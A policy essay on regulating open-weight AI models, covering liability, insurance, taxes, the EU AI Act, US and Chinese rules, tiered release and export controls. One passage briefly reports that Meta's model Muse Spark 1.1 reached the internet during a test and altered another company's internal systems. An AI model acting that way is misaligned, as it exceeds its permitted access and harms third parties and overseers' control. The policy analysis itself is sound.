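Negligence can work better than strict liability here, because a careful firm owes nothing. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets, might cause a $200 billion disaster, and can choose among three levels of safety. The costs and risks below are Ramakrishnan's, and the totals are calculated from them.

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Firm's expected total under strict liability | Society's expected total |
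|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2,010 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1,050 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Under strict liability the firm chooses the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are best for society. If courts excuse any firm that takes the advanced measures, the firm will take them, because they cost $50 million and the basic ones leave it with an expected total cost of $60 million. If courts excuse only a firm that takes the comprehensive measures, which cost $200 million, the firm stays with the basic ones and risks bankruptcy. These figures therefore don't support Ramakrishnan's expectation that negligence would encourage the comprehensive measures too. Negligence can improve the firm's choice, but too strict a standard can undo that improvement.

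### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to insure against the harm they might cause. An insurer covering the full 1 trillion in harm would charge at least 10 billion, so the firm would release the model only if the release was worth at least that much to it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the model and charge the firm less if its safeguards were better.

No insurer could pay 1 trillion, however. A more realistic requirement to insure for 50 billion would cost the firm about 0.5 billion. The firm would also have a 1 percent chance of losing its own 10 billion, which adds 0.1 billion in expected losses. It would then face 0.6 billion of the 10 billion expected harm, which is six times as much as before but still only 6 percent of the total.

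Open-weight models are also harder to insure. Insurers usually sell cover for a year at a time, and if a hosted model turns out to be dangerous, the insurer can refuse to renew and the provider has to shut the model down. If the weights are public, copies stay in circulation after the insurer refuses to renew, and any later harm is uninsured. To prevent this, the developer would have to buy many years of cover before release, when the insurer knows least about the risk.

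Insurers have become more reluctant to cover AI. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from business policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) attributes such exclusions to uncertainty and disagreement about the risks. Some insurers at Lloyd's of London cover businesses for costly mistakes made by the chatbots they use, but there seems to be no public example of a policy that covers a developer for what other people do with its published weights.

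### Making the whole industry pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that when one leading AI company causes a catastrophe it cannot fully pay for, the others should cover the rest. American insurers already back one another in a similar way through state guaranty associations, which pay policyholders when an insurer fails. Each AI company's share would depend on its risk, estimated from factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

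If ten firms worth $10 billion each shared liability, they could pay up to $100 billion. That would cover most of the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which Friedman puts at $125 billion, but less than 1% of the estimated $16 trillion that the Covid-19 pandemic cost the United States. In the example, the industry would expect to pay $1 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm.

The scheme would also give firms a reason to watch one another. If one of the ten plans the dangerous release, each of the other nine faces a 1 percent chance of losing 10 billion. Together they should be willing to spend up to 0.9 billion to prevent it, for instance by sharing safety tools or paying for outside audits. A firm might take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's simplest answer is that the others pay nothing until the responsible firm has lost everything, so that firm is no better off than it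 is now.

This arrangement would give developers of closed models a strong reason to oppose their rivals' open-weight releases. That pressure would partly make the public safer and partly protect the closed developers' profits. A formula based on revenue would also charge too little for a model that its developer gives away, and a foreign developer could stay outside the scheme. Friedman acknowledges that shared liability does little if courts rarely find anyone liable, which is a real possibility when victims cannot trace the model.

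### Deposits and near misses

A government could make a developer deposit money before releasing a model, as many mining companies must before they dig, to guarantee that they restore the land. This would stop the developer from spending the money or moving it abroad before victims can claim it. But a firm cannot deposit more than it is worth, so a deposit would not raise the limit on what it can pay. It is also harder to decide when to return the deposit. Inspectors can check that a mine has been restored, but copies of a model can stay in use indefinitely. The government could return the money in stages as better models make the old one less useful to criminals.

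Another approach is to make a firm pay for a possible catastrophe before it happens. Weil's article *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (forthcoming in the Oregon Law Review, 2027) proposes combining strict liability with punitive damages, which are payments beyond what the victim lost. The firm would owe these damages after a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, while it can still pay.

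Suppose a firm worth 10 billion releases a model that has a 1 percent chance of doing 100 billion of harm. The expected harm is 1 billion, but the firm can pay at most 10 billion, so it expects to pay only 0.1 billion. If the release also has a 20 percent chance of causing a near miss, punitive damages of 4.5 billion after each near miss would make up the remaining 0.9 billion. If the possible harm were 1 trillion, the punitive damages would have to be 49.5 billion, about five times what the firm is worth.

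Punitive damages for near misses therefore help with large disasters but not with the very largest. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages should seldom exceed about nine times the compensation, which may be small after a near miss. Some disasters may come without a near miss first. Even when there is one, the developer of an open-weight model learns of the danger too late to withdraw the model.

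### Why liability needs regulation beside it

Liability can discourage a developer from finding out how dangerous its model is. If the developer tests the model, finds a problem and releases the model anyway, victims can use the test results to show that the developer knew the risk, and a jury may add punitive damages. If it never runs the test, victims have less evidence of what it knew. Under a harsh liability rule, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised against running its worst-case test of gpt-oss, or at least against reporting the results.

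Ramakrishnan considers this particularly worrying because society depends on developers to discover most of the risks. Strict liability would not solve the problem, since evidence that a model caused harm would be even more costly to the developer. Ramakrishnan concludes that a government body or independent experts should have the power to make developers investigate and reduce risks before harm occurs. Companies may gain influence over such a regulator, or know far more than it does, so Ramakrishnan would keep liability as a backup for dangers the regulator misses.

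Weil puts more trust in liability. A regulator has to decide how dangerous a model is before anyone knows, and experts disagree widely. Courts can wait for the evidence and make the developer pay for the harm that occurred. But the developer still has to estimate what it will pay when it decides whether to release the model, so the disagreement remains and the decision depends on the developer's own estimate.

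### Taxes when developers are too optimistic

Under a Pigouvian tax on release, victims would not have to trace harm to its source, and the government could collect the tax before the developer went bankrupt. Guerreiro and colleagues studied whether such a tax, or liability, can work when developers and the public disagree about the danger.

Their model has one developer, *N* households and two periods. Each user values an AI system at *b*, after allowing for any harm it may do to the user personally, and the developer can charge that full amount. Each additional user also exposes every household to an expected harm of *e*. The developer suffers a share *χ* of what a household suffers, either 0 or 1. Wide release benefits society if:

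*b* ≥ (*N* + *χ*)*e*

A developer left to itself considers only *χe*, and its estimate of *e* is too low. In the first period it can try the system on a limited number of users, *μ*. The chance that this reveals useful information about the danger is:

(*μ* / *κ*)^*α*

Here *κ* is the number of users needed to be certain of learning something, and *α* is below 1, so the earliest users add the most to the chance of learning. In the second period the developer can sell the system to everyone or withdraw it.

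A tax on realised harm is equivalent to strict liability. If the developer and the regulator hold the same beliefs, it leads to the best outcome. Suppose instead each user would pay 100, the regulator expects 150 of harm per user, and the developer expects 60. The regulator wants no release, but the developer goes ahead because it expects to keep 40 per user after the tax.

A tax on expected harm uses the regulator's estimate, so the developer would owe 150 per user and would not release. In the model, such a tax can get the final decision right, but it generally gets the size of the trial wrong. An optimistic developer thinks good news is more likely, so it values a trial more and tries the system on too many people. If *α* is one half, a developer whose estimate of the trial's benefit-to-cost ratio is twice the regulator's will run a trial four times as large. Correcting this would require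 taxing optimists more heavily, but they would then pretend to be pessimists. A single rate suits only the average developer.

Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator can reach the best outcome by limiting the number of users in the trial, then using the results to approve or forbid wider release. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes. This approach also works if the developer cannot pay for large harms, which they model by capping the tax at sales revenue. A tax on realised harm fails under that cap, even when everyone agrees about the risk. The cap would be zero for a model that its developer gives away.

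Guerreiro and colleagues' conclusion depends on who is right about the danger. They measure success by the regulator's beliefs and assume that developers are never more pessimistic than the regulator. If the regulator overestimates the danger, it will forbid releases that would have done more good than harm and that liability would have allowed. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability can work well when developers understand the risks much better than the regulator, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can enforce payment.

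Andrei and Garlappi (2025), in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation*, suggest a payment that depends on what happens. Each firm would receive or pay:

(*a* − *A*) × *p*

Here *a* is the firm's own effort, such as its spending on security, *A* is the industry average, and *p* is a price that rises when the overall outcome is worse than expected. With an average of 10 and a price of 3, a firm that spends 14 receives 12 and one that spends 6 pays 12. The payments balance, and each firm can act on what it knows without revealing it. The scheme assumes very many small firms that can each do a little more or less. It might encourage spending on defence, but it fits poorly where a handful of developers each decide whether to publish a model.

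### Whether an open-weight release can have a trial

In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, a trial is valuable because the developer can withdraw the system afterwards. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which only the first period counts. The regulator should then allow the release if its expected benefit at least equals its expected harm, and forbid it otherwise. This rule does not allow for waiting to learn more, although a developer can try a model as a hosted service before deciding whether to publish the weights.

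Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos model in April 2026, which Guerreiro and colleagues cite as a real example of a limited trial. A regulator could require a longer hosted period than the roughly ten days Moonshot gave Kimi K3. A hosted period would show how people use the model with the provider's safeguards in place, but not what they could do after removing those safeguards.

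To learn that, the developer would have to let some outsiders modify the weights, and anyone who receives a copy can leak it, as happened with LLaMA. Suppose it would take 10,000 ordinary users to be certain about the danger, *α* is one half, and each person with a copy has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it. Giving the weights to 100 people would have a 10 percent chance of revealing the danger and a 63 percent chance of causing a leak. With ten people, the chances would be about 3 percent and 10 percent. Skilled testers can learn much more than the same number of ordinary users, and they can work on the developer's own machines without taking a copy. A trial of open weights therefore has to rely mainly on a small number of experts trying to make the model dangerous.

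## Testing and approval before release

A regulator that approves a faulty car can order a recall, and one that approves a dangerous closed model can order the provider to switch it off. Neither order works well for published weights, so the regulator's best chance to prevent harm comes before publication.

The time between a model's unveiling and its release can be short. For Kimi K3, it was about ten days. After the unveiling, a regulator can still delay or forbid the release, but the developer can no longer filter the training data without training the model again.

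### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products. Under the basic duties listed on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, a provider must write technical documentation for the authorities, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

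Providers of open models don't have to write the technical documentation or the explanation for other companies. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute the model. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash should meet the licence condition because it uses the MIT licence, but a model with a more restrictive licence may not.

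The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 3* page ties that risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. Outsiders can inspect an open model, which is a reason to ask its provider for less paperwork, but publishing the weights does not reduce the danger of what the model can do. According to Tse and colleagues' summary of the rules, the provider of an open model with systemic risk must evaluate it, test it against deliberate attacks, report serious incidents and maintain its cybersecurity.

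The Act as adopted presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Such thresholds become outdated quickly. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above the threshold, but the far more capable DeepSeek-V3.2 is below it. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, but only after it becomes aware of the model.

The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, providers must notify the Office when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. The Office can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing and require a provider to reduce risks. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's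 *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The €15 million maximum applies to any company with a turnover below €500 million, so a developer that earns little because it gives its models away can still face a substantial fine.

The AI Office prefers to begin with technical discussions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. The Office may not have enough staff to do much more. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

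### What recalling published weights could mean

The Act does not require a permit to publish a model, but the European Commission may ask a provider to restrict a model's supply, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate", according to the Commission's *Article 93* page. The AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the provider first. If the provider offers commitments to reduce systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said it could recall models "in extreme cases".

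The Act's list of definitions defines "recall" only for an AI system, which is roughly a model together with the software that makes it usable, and not for a model alone. Recalling a system means any measure that aims to return it to the provider, take it out of service or disable its use. Withdrawing a system means any measure that aims to stop its further supply. Lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026, but it still defines both words only for systems, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* shows.

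If the Commission applied the same definitions to weights, a withdrawal could require the developer to delete its files and ask other sites to remove their copies. For a recall, the developer might also have to tell European hosts and businesses to stop running the model. Returning a copy would achieve nothing, since its holder could keep another. Because the definitions cover measures that aim at a result, whether or not they achieve it, a developer could arguably comply while thousands of copies remained in use. Established companies would probably stop using the model, but criminals would keep using it.

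An order to restrict supply would be more useful before the weights are public. However, the Act describes a provider as someone who develops a model *and* places it on the market, and does not count models still in research and development as general-purpose models. A literal reading gives the Commission little basis for stopping a developer's first release. But offering a hosted service also places a model on the market, so if a developer does this in Europe first, the Commission could ask it not to publish the weights. This is a legal reason to favour a hosted period before release, in addition to what the developer can learn from it.

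The rules cover foreign providers and free models, but only when the model is supplied in the course of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads a modified version may not be covered. According to Tse and colleagues, a company that significantly changes a model's abilities or systemic risk becomes a provider itself.

The July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a provider builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. They ban systems that produce sexual images of people without consent, or sexual images of children, if the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The introduction to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says these precautions should hold up against foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant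 technical modification". If people do get around them, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, and the text names open-source release as an example of a distribution method.

Lawmakers evidently accepted that a developer can do less after an open release. But fine-tuning a model to remove its safeguards is arguably a significant technical modification, so a provider might not have to prevent it. If regulators applied the same standard to weapons or hacking, they would miss the main way people misuse open-weight models.

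### The United States

The Trump administration began a voluntary safety review of AI models in 2026. It has published little about the review, which apparently leaves out open-weight models. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open-weight models would be a terrible idea but sees no reason to exempt them from safety checks.

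Meta's plans show why the reported exemption for open-weight models is hard to justify. During a security test, the testing company's configuration error let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and the model altered another company's internal systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Doing so would exempt 1.2 from the review, even though Meta would be less able to correct a similar fault once the weights were public.

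Developers can test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, so that the result doesn't depend on whether the safeguards survive. This answers the common objection that testing is pointless because users can strip the safeguards out. MacCarthy instead replies that people can remove the safeguards of closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That reply is weak, because the provider of a closed model can still watch for misuse and cut off the user.

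California and New York have passed their own laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Amodei describes both as transparency laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, by the time they release a new model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. The law treats letting others copy or modify a model as deployment, so these duties still apply when a developer publishes the weights.

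New York's legislature first passed a bill that would have forbidden releases posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law, due to take effect in January 2027, relies on disclosure instead. Neither state can refuse permission for a release. Published assessments may still help insurers, courts or customers, and a developer may hesitate to release a model after publicly describing its serious dangers.

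### China

According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI services apply to both open and closed models. They deal mostly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and less with dangerous abilities. A company must pass a security assessment before launching a service for the public in China that could influence opinion. Because this duty applies to services, a developer that only uploads weights for others to run may not trigger it.

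China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has issued guidance that addresses open models more directly. According to Tse and colleagues, the committee asks developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Warnings can help businesses use a model safely, but they do little to stop someone who intends to misuse it.

### How exemptions affect the choice to publish

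A rule that treats open and closed models differently can change which kind a developer chooses. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect with two hypothetical companies. A developer builds a model with performance *α*₀ and decides how open to make it, on a scale from 0 to 1. A second company then fine-tunes the model for a particular use, raising its performance to *α*₁, and the two share the revenue.

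Fine-tuning is cheaper when the model is more open. The developer, however, gives up fees in return for a gain in reputation. The regulator chooses a level of openness, *θ*, and imposes a cost, *p*, on any developer that stays below it. This cost represents the duties from which open models are exempt. The developer keeps its model closed if:

*p* < *θ*(*δ* + *α*₀/*α*₁ − *ε* − *c*)*α*₁

Here *δ* is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, *ε* is the gain in reputation from an open one, and *c* is the cost of running the model. Suppose *α*₀ and *α*₁ are both 1, *δ* is 0.8, *ε* is 0.15 and *c* is 0.01. A closed model then earns the developer 0.79 before any regulatory cost. If the regulator sets *θ* at 0.25, the developer will open its model only if staying closed costs it at least 0.41:

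| Required openness | Cost of staying closed | Developer's choice | Developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.30 | Stay closed and bear the cost | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | Open the model to the required level | 0.38 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | Leave the market | 0 |

At the higher standard, the developer would lose 0.03 by releasing the model openly and 0.11 by releasing it closed, so it releases nothing. These figures are calculated with the revenue share and the model's performance held fixed. In the full economic model, the second company decides how much to improve the AI model, and the two companies bargain over the revenue with the rule in mind.

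Qiu and colleagues find that when a developer's model is weak, a well-chosen rule can benefit both the developer and a second company, because the second company can improve the model a great deal. Opening a strong model mainly transfers money from its developer to the second company. The developer earns more by keeping such a model closed and may treat the penalty as an ordinary business expense.

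Qiu and colleagues treat openness as generally beneficial and leave out safety risks, but their calculation applies equally to dangerous models. Excluding open-weight models from a safety review has the same effect as charging developers for keeping their models closed. In the example, if the review cost a developer 0.50 in delays and extra work, the developer would open its model to avoid it. The American exclusion could therefore encourage some developers to release their models' weights, which nobody can reverse. The EU avoids most of this problem because its exemption does not cover the most capable models.

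### Mandatory tests for the most capable models

Amodei's proposal would require a qualified third party to run the same tests on every model, open or closed, trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of human control, and the automation of AI research that could make the other dangers worse. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release.

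Amodei compares testing and approving AI models before release to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft in the United States. A government agency could run the tests itself, or it could authorise and inspect private testers. Private testers might work faster and keep up with the technology better, but if developers choose and pay them, lenient testers will attract more business. The government could prevent this by assigning a tester to each model.

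Critics suspect companies such as Anthropic of supporting regulation to protect their own business. Compulsory tests do favour large companies, since a test that costs 5 million is a minor expense for a company with revenue of 10 billion but could bankrupt a start-up with 10 million in the bank. In its July statement, Anthropic welcomed industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would help small developers, but not one that builds a leading model cheaply. The government could pay for that developer's tests.

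An official with the power to block models could also use it to punish a company or help its rival. Amodei would limit the power to the four kinds of risk and add protections against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, which his essay does not specify. Published criteria and a quick appeal to a court would help. Lobbying can also weaken a rule, and the reported exemption for open-weight models in the American review seems to be an example.

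A threshold based on computing is easy to check before training begins, but it will become outdated, as the EU's has. It can also miss later improvements, such as the fine-tuning that turned GLM-5.2 into GLM-5.3. A better rule would use computing to decide which models to examine first, then use their measured abilities to decide which need the full tests. Tse and colleagues would also have developers repeat the relevant tests after any material change to a model's training, tools or release.

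### Release in tiers

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, want to replace the choice between open and closed models with several levels of access. They would open a model further only when there is credible evidence that its developer can control the risks. Government AI safety institutes would develop the tests and thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Formal international standards could follow, but they take too long to be the starting point.

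Most models could still be open to everyone. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer could let only researchers whose credentials it has checked download the weights. Özcan and colleagues compare this to the medical databases dbGaP and UK Biobank, which restrict access to trusted users. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment, without receiving the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any level of open access.

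The comparison with medical databases has a weakness, because one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to leak a model. LLaMA leaked even though Meta had checked the applicants. Sandboxes are much safer, though less convenient for research that requires changing the weights. Developers should therefore offer downloads only of models that would do limited damage if leaked.

Shared standards would at least stop each developer from setting its own. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek published, with few restrictions, an updated R1 that outscored Opus 4 on an overall measure of ability. The scores did not measure help with weapons, so they don't show that R1 was equally dangerous. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, adds that within weeks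 of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released similar models without presenting comparable tests.

Experts may still disagree about where to set the thresholds. Özcan and colleagues describe two reports on AI and biological weapons. The US National Academies of Sciences focused on specialised tools for designing proteins and other biological material, and found that these could not produce a pandemic pathogen on their own. The research organisation RAND looked mainly at general language models and warned that they were approaching expert performance. Both agreed that making such a weapon still took considerable expertise, but regulators who read only one report could reach very different views of how urgent the problem was, depending on which one they read.

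### The November 2026 framework

Tse and colleagues, whose framework comes partly from a company that publishes weights, adapt the idea of tiers to open-weight models by having developers place each model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the risk would remain acceptable even after someone removed the safeguards, so the developer can publish the model. In the yellow zone, the developer releases the model in stages, restricts access to vetted users, or offers a hosted version while it evaluates whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

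An open-weight model can fall in a stricter zone than a closed model with the same abilities, because its developer can't rely on filters or account bans. To judge the danger, the developer considers where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what those people could make it do, and how well society could cope. The developer should let auditors examine and modify the weights, as well as prompt the finished model. A model more capable than the best closed models needs the most intensive tests and a third-party audit, while one well below that level needs only simple checks.

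The framework deliberately gives no formula for combining these factors. This lets a developer consider unusual risks, but it could also lead two developers to opposite conclusions about the same model. Tse and colleagues also say that a society's ability to cope can determine whether a release is acceptable. But published weights reach well-protected and badly protected countries at the same time, so a developer that considers only its own country will underestimate the harm elsewhere.

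| Proposal | Models that need the closest examination | Who judges | What stops a full release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Those above a computing threshold | Third-party testers, then the government | Unacceptable risk in one of four areas |
| Özcan and colleagues | Those that exceed safety thresholds | Developers, using standards from safety institutes and specialists | Too little evidence that the risks are under control |
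| Tse and colleagues | Those near or beyond the frontier | The developer, with outside auditors | A yellow- or red-zone rating |

The framework's practical example is GLM-5.3, which Z.ai gave to selected security partners before publishing the weights. A law could require this early access for any model with unusually strong hacking abilities.

Such a law would need to say who counts as a defender. If the developer chooses the defenders, it may favour its own customers, and a government may favour domestic companies. A small hospital is unlikely to be on either list, but it could still benefit if its software suppliers are included, since they can repair a flaw for all their customers. The law should also limit the waiting period, because a developer could otherwise use it to keep selling exclusive access.

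### Burden of proof and wrong refusals

When test results are unclear, the outcome depends on whether the regulator must show that a model is dangerous or the developer must show that it is safe enough to release. The AI Act puts the burden on the regulator, because the Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern". Özcan and colleagues would put it on the developer. Amodei's essay contains both ideas. He proposes blocking models that fail to meet high safety standards, but his detailed proposal lets the government act only if it finds an unacceptable risk.

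No test can prove that a model is harmless, and researchers have not agreed on a standard way to simulate an attacker. If developers had to prove safety anyway, a cautious official could reject every model. For most models, the regulator should therefore have to identify a danger before blocking release. For the few that might help someone cause mass deaths, it makes more sense to require the developer to show that the model passes a defined set of tests, because a mistaken approval could do enormous and permanent harm.

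A mistaken refusal also does harm, but the regulator can correct it. Suppose wrongly withholding a safe model costs society 10 a year, and wrongly publishing a dangerous one costs it 80. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous and a refusal lasts *t* years, the regulator should refuse when:

80*p* > 10*t*(1 − *p*)

If a refusal lasts one year, this means refusing any model with more than about an 11 percent chance of being dangerous. If correcting a mistaken refusal takes three years, the threshold rises to about 27 percent. A regulator that reconsiders its decisions quickly can therefore be more cautious at first.

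Officials may be slow to approve models, because the public will blame them if one they approved causes a disaster, but few people will notice the benefits lost when they refuse one. Amodei complains in the same essay that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the American and European approval process. A similar delay would make no sense for AI models, since open-weight models have recently caught up with closed ones in about half a year. A law could set a deadline of a few weeks and require the regulator to publish its reasons if it needs longer.

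Even a quick and accurate regulator can block releases only by developers within its jurisdiction. If it blocks a domestic model while a foreign company publishes an equivalent one, users lose a supplier and the public gains little safety. Anthropic acknowledges that tests would have to be global to be effective, which would require China's agreement. MacCarthy proposes requiring every model, foreign or domestic, to pass the tests before it can enter the American market. That would give foreign developers who want American customers a reason to take part, but others could still upload their weights for anyone to download.

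## Controls on trade, hosting and use after release

A government that cannot stop a foreign developer from uploading weights can still regulate many of the companies involved afterwards. It can tell chipmakers whom to supply, data centres whom to serve and its own contractors which models to use. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Anyone can copy a published file without permission, so the controls have to target something else that users need, such as the machines that run the largest models.

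### What US export law covers

Export law lets a government require a licence before a company sends certain goods or technology abroad. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended this requirement to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, the rule exempted weights that anyone could download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, even if they were trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

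The rule would therefore have covered fewer closed models each time a better open-weight model came out. If open-weight models trail by about five months, an American company would need a licence only for models with abilities less than about five months old. This makes sense because a foreign buyer gains little from a closed model that is no better than one it can download.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, June 2026) described the licence requirement for weights as unenforced. Even if enforced, the requirement would not have applied to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, because their weights are public.

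The US government might have more power just before publication than after it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that giving someone a model's weights probably counts as releasing the technology. The Commerce Department could therefore try to make an American developer get a licence before publishing, although the developer might argue that publication is protected speech. After publication, the general exemption for published software probably applies. A Chinese developer that trains and publishes its model in China is much harder for the department to reach, both before and after publication.

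### Whether remote access is an export

The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 concerned models whose weights never left Anthropic's control. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the Commerce Department's two legal grounds: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation that lets the department inform a company that certain exports need a licence. But as Harvard Law Review points out, that regulation deals with military-intelligence uses in a set of countries including Russia and China, while the directive covered foreign nationals everywhere and named no such use.

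It is also unclear what Anthropic exported, because a customer in Paris sends a question and receives an answer but never sees the weights. US rules treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export". However, the department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

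The department could reply that customers can distill a model they can query, so access slowly transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version a computer runs, yet the definition of a deemed export excludes that version. If the possibility of difficult reconstruction does not make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one.

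A narrower theory treats individual answers as exports. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that instructions for a missile guidance system are controlled information whether an engineer or a model writes them. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of weapons. Every model gave information that would probably need a licence in at least one category, although nobody tested the answers by building anything. Under this theory, the provider is the exporter because it decides who gets access, and it can be liable even if a user tricked the model.

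The theory fits the June letter badly because the letter restricted whole models. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the directive. Three days later the department let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and soon lifted the remaining controls after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. In *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, Cody (2026) thinks the restriction was hard to sustain while others offered comparable capabilities.

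When someone runs downloaded weights at home, there is no provider to regulate. But an American cloud company that runs a Chinese model for foreign customers decides who gets access, so it might count as the exporter of the model's answers. Neither the department nor the courts appear to have settled this.

### China's draft export list

China took a different approach to remote access when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but it does not cover foreigners' use of them through a website, an app or a programming interface.

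Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, much as published weights were under the American rule. New open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which could be a formality or could let officials refuse a release while the weights are still private. If officials could refuse, the Chinese government would have a power over Chinese developers that the US government lacks over American ones.

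Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The draft list did not stop the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and even a final list cannot affect copies of earlier models or developers in other countries.

### The threat of sanctions against Moonshot

A few days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of breaking US export controls. He said Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which the US bars from sale to Chinese companies, and had used others in Thailand, probably for training. He also said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable, changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan (2026)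 in *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*.

Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and that more than 230 technology companies and organisations joined Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta in warning against broad restrictions. Moonshot published K3's weights on schedule.

The effect of a penalty depends on which list the company is put on. The Commerce Department's Entity List restricts what others may supply to a company, but does not forbid anyone to use what the company gives away. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was on that list when it published what the US standards agency called the most capable open-weight model yet for hacking. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that a government panel had approved adding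 DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the list, but that the administration had held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

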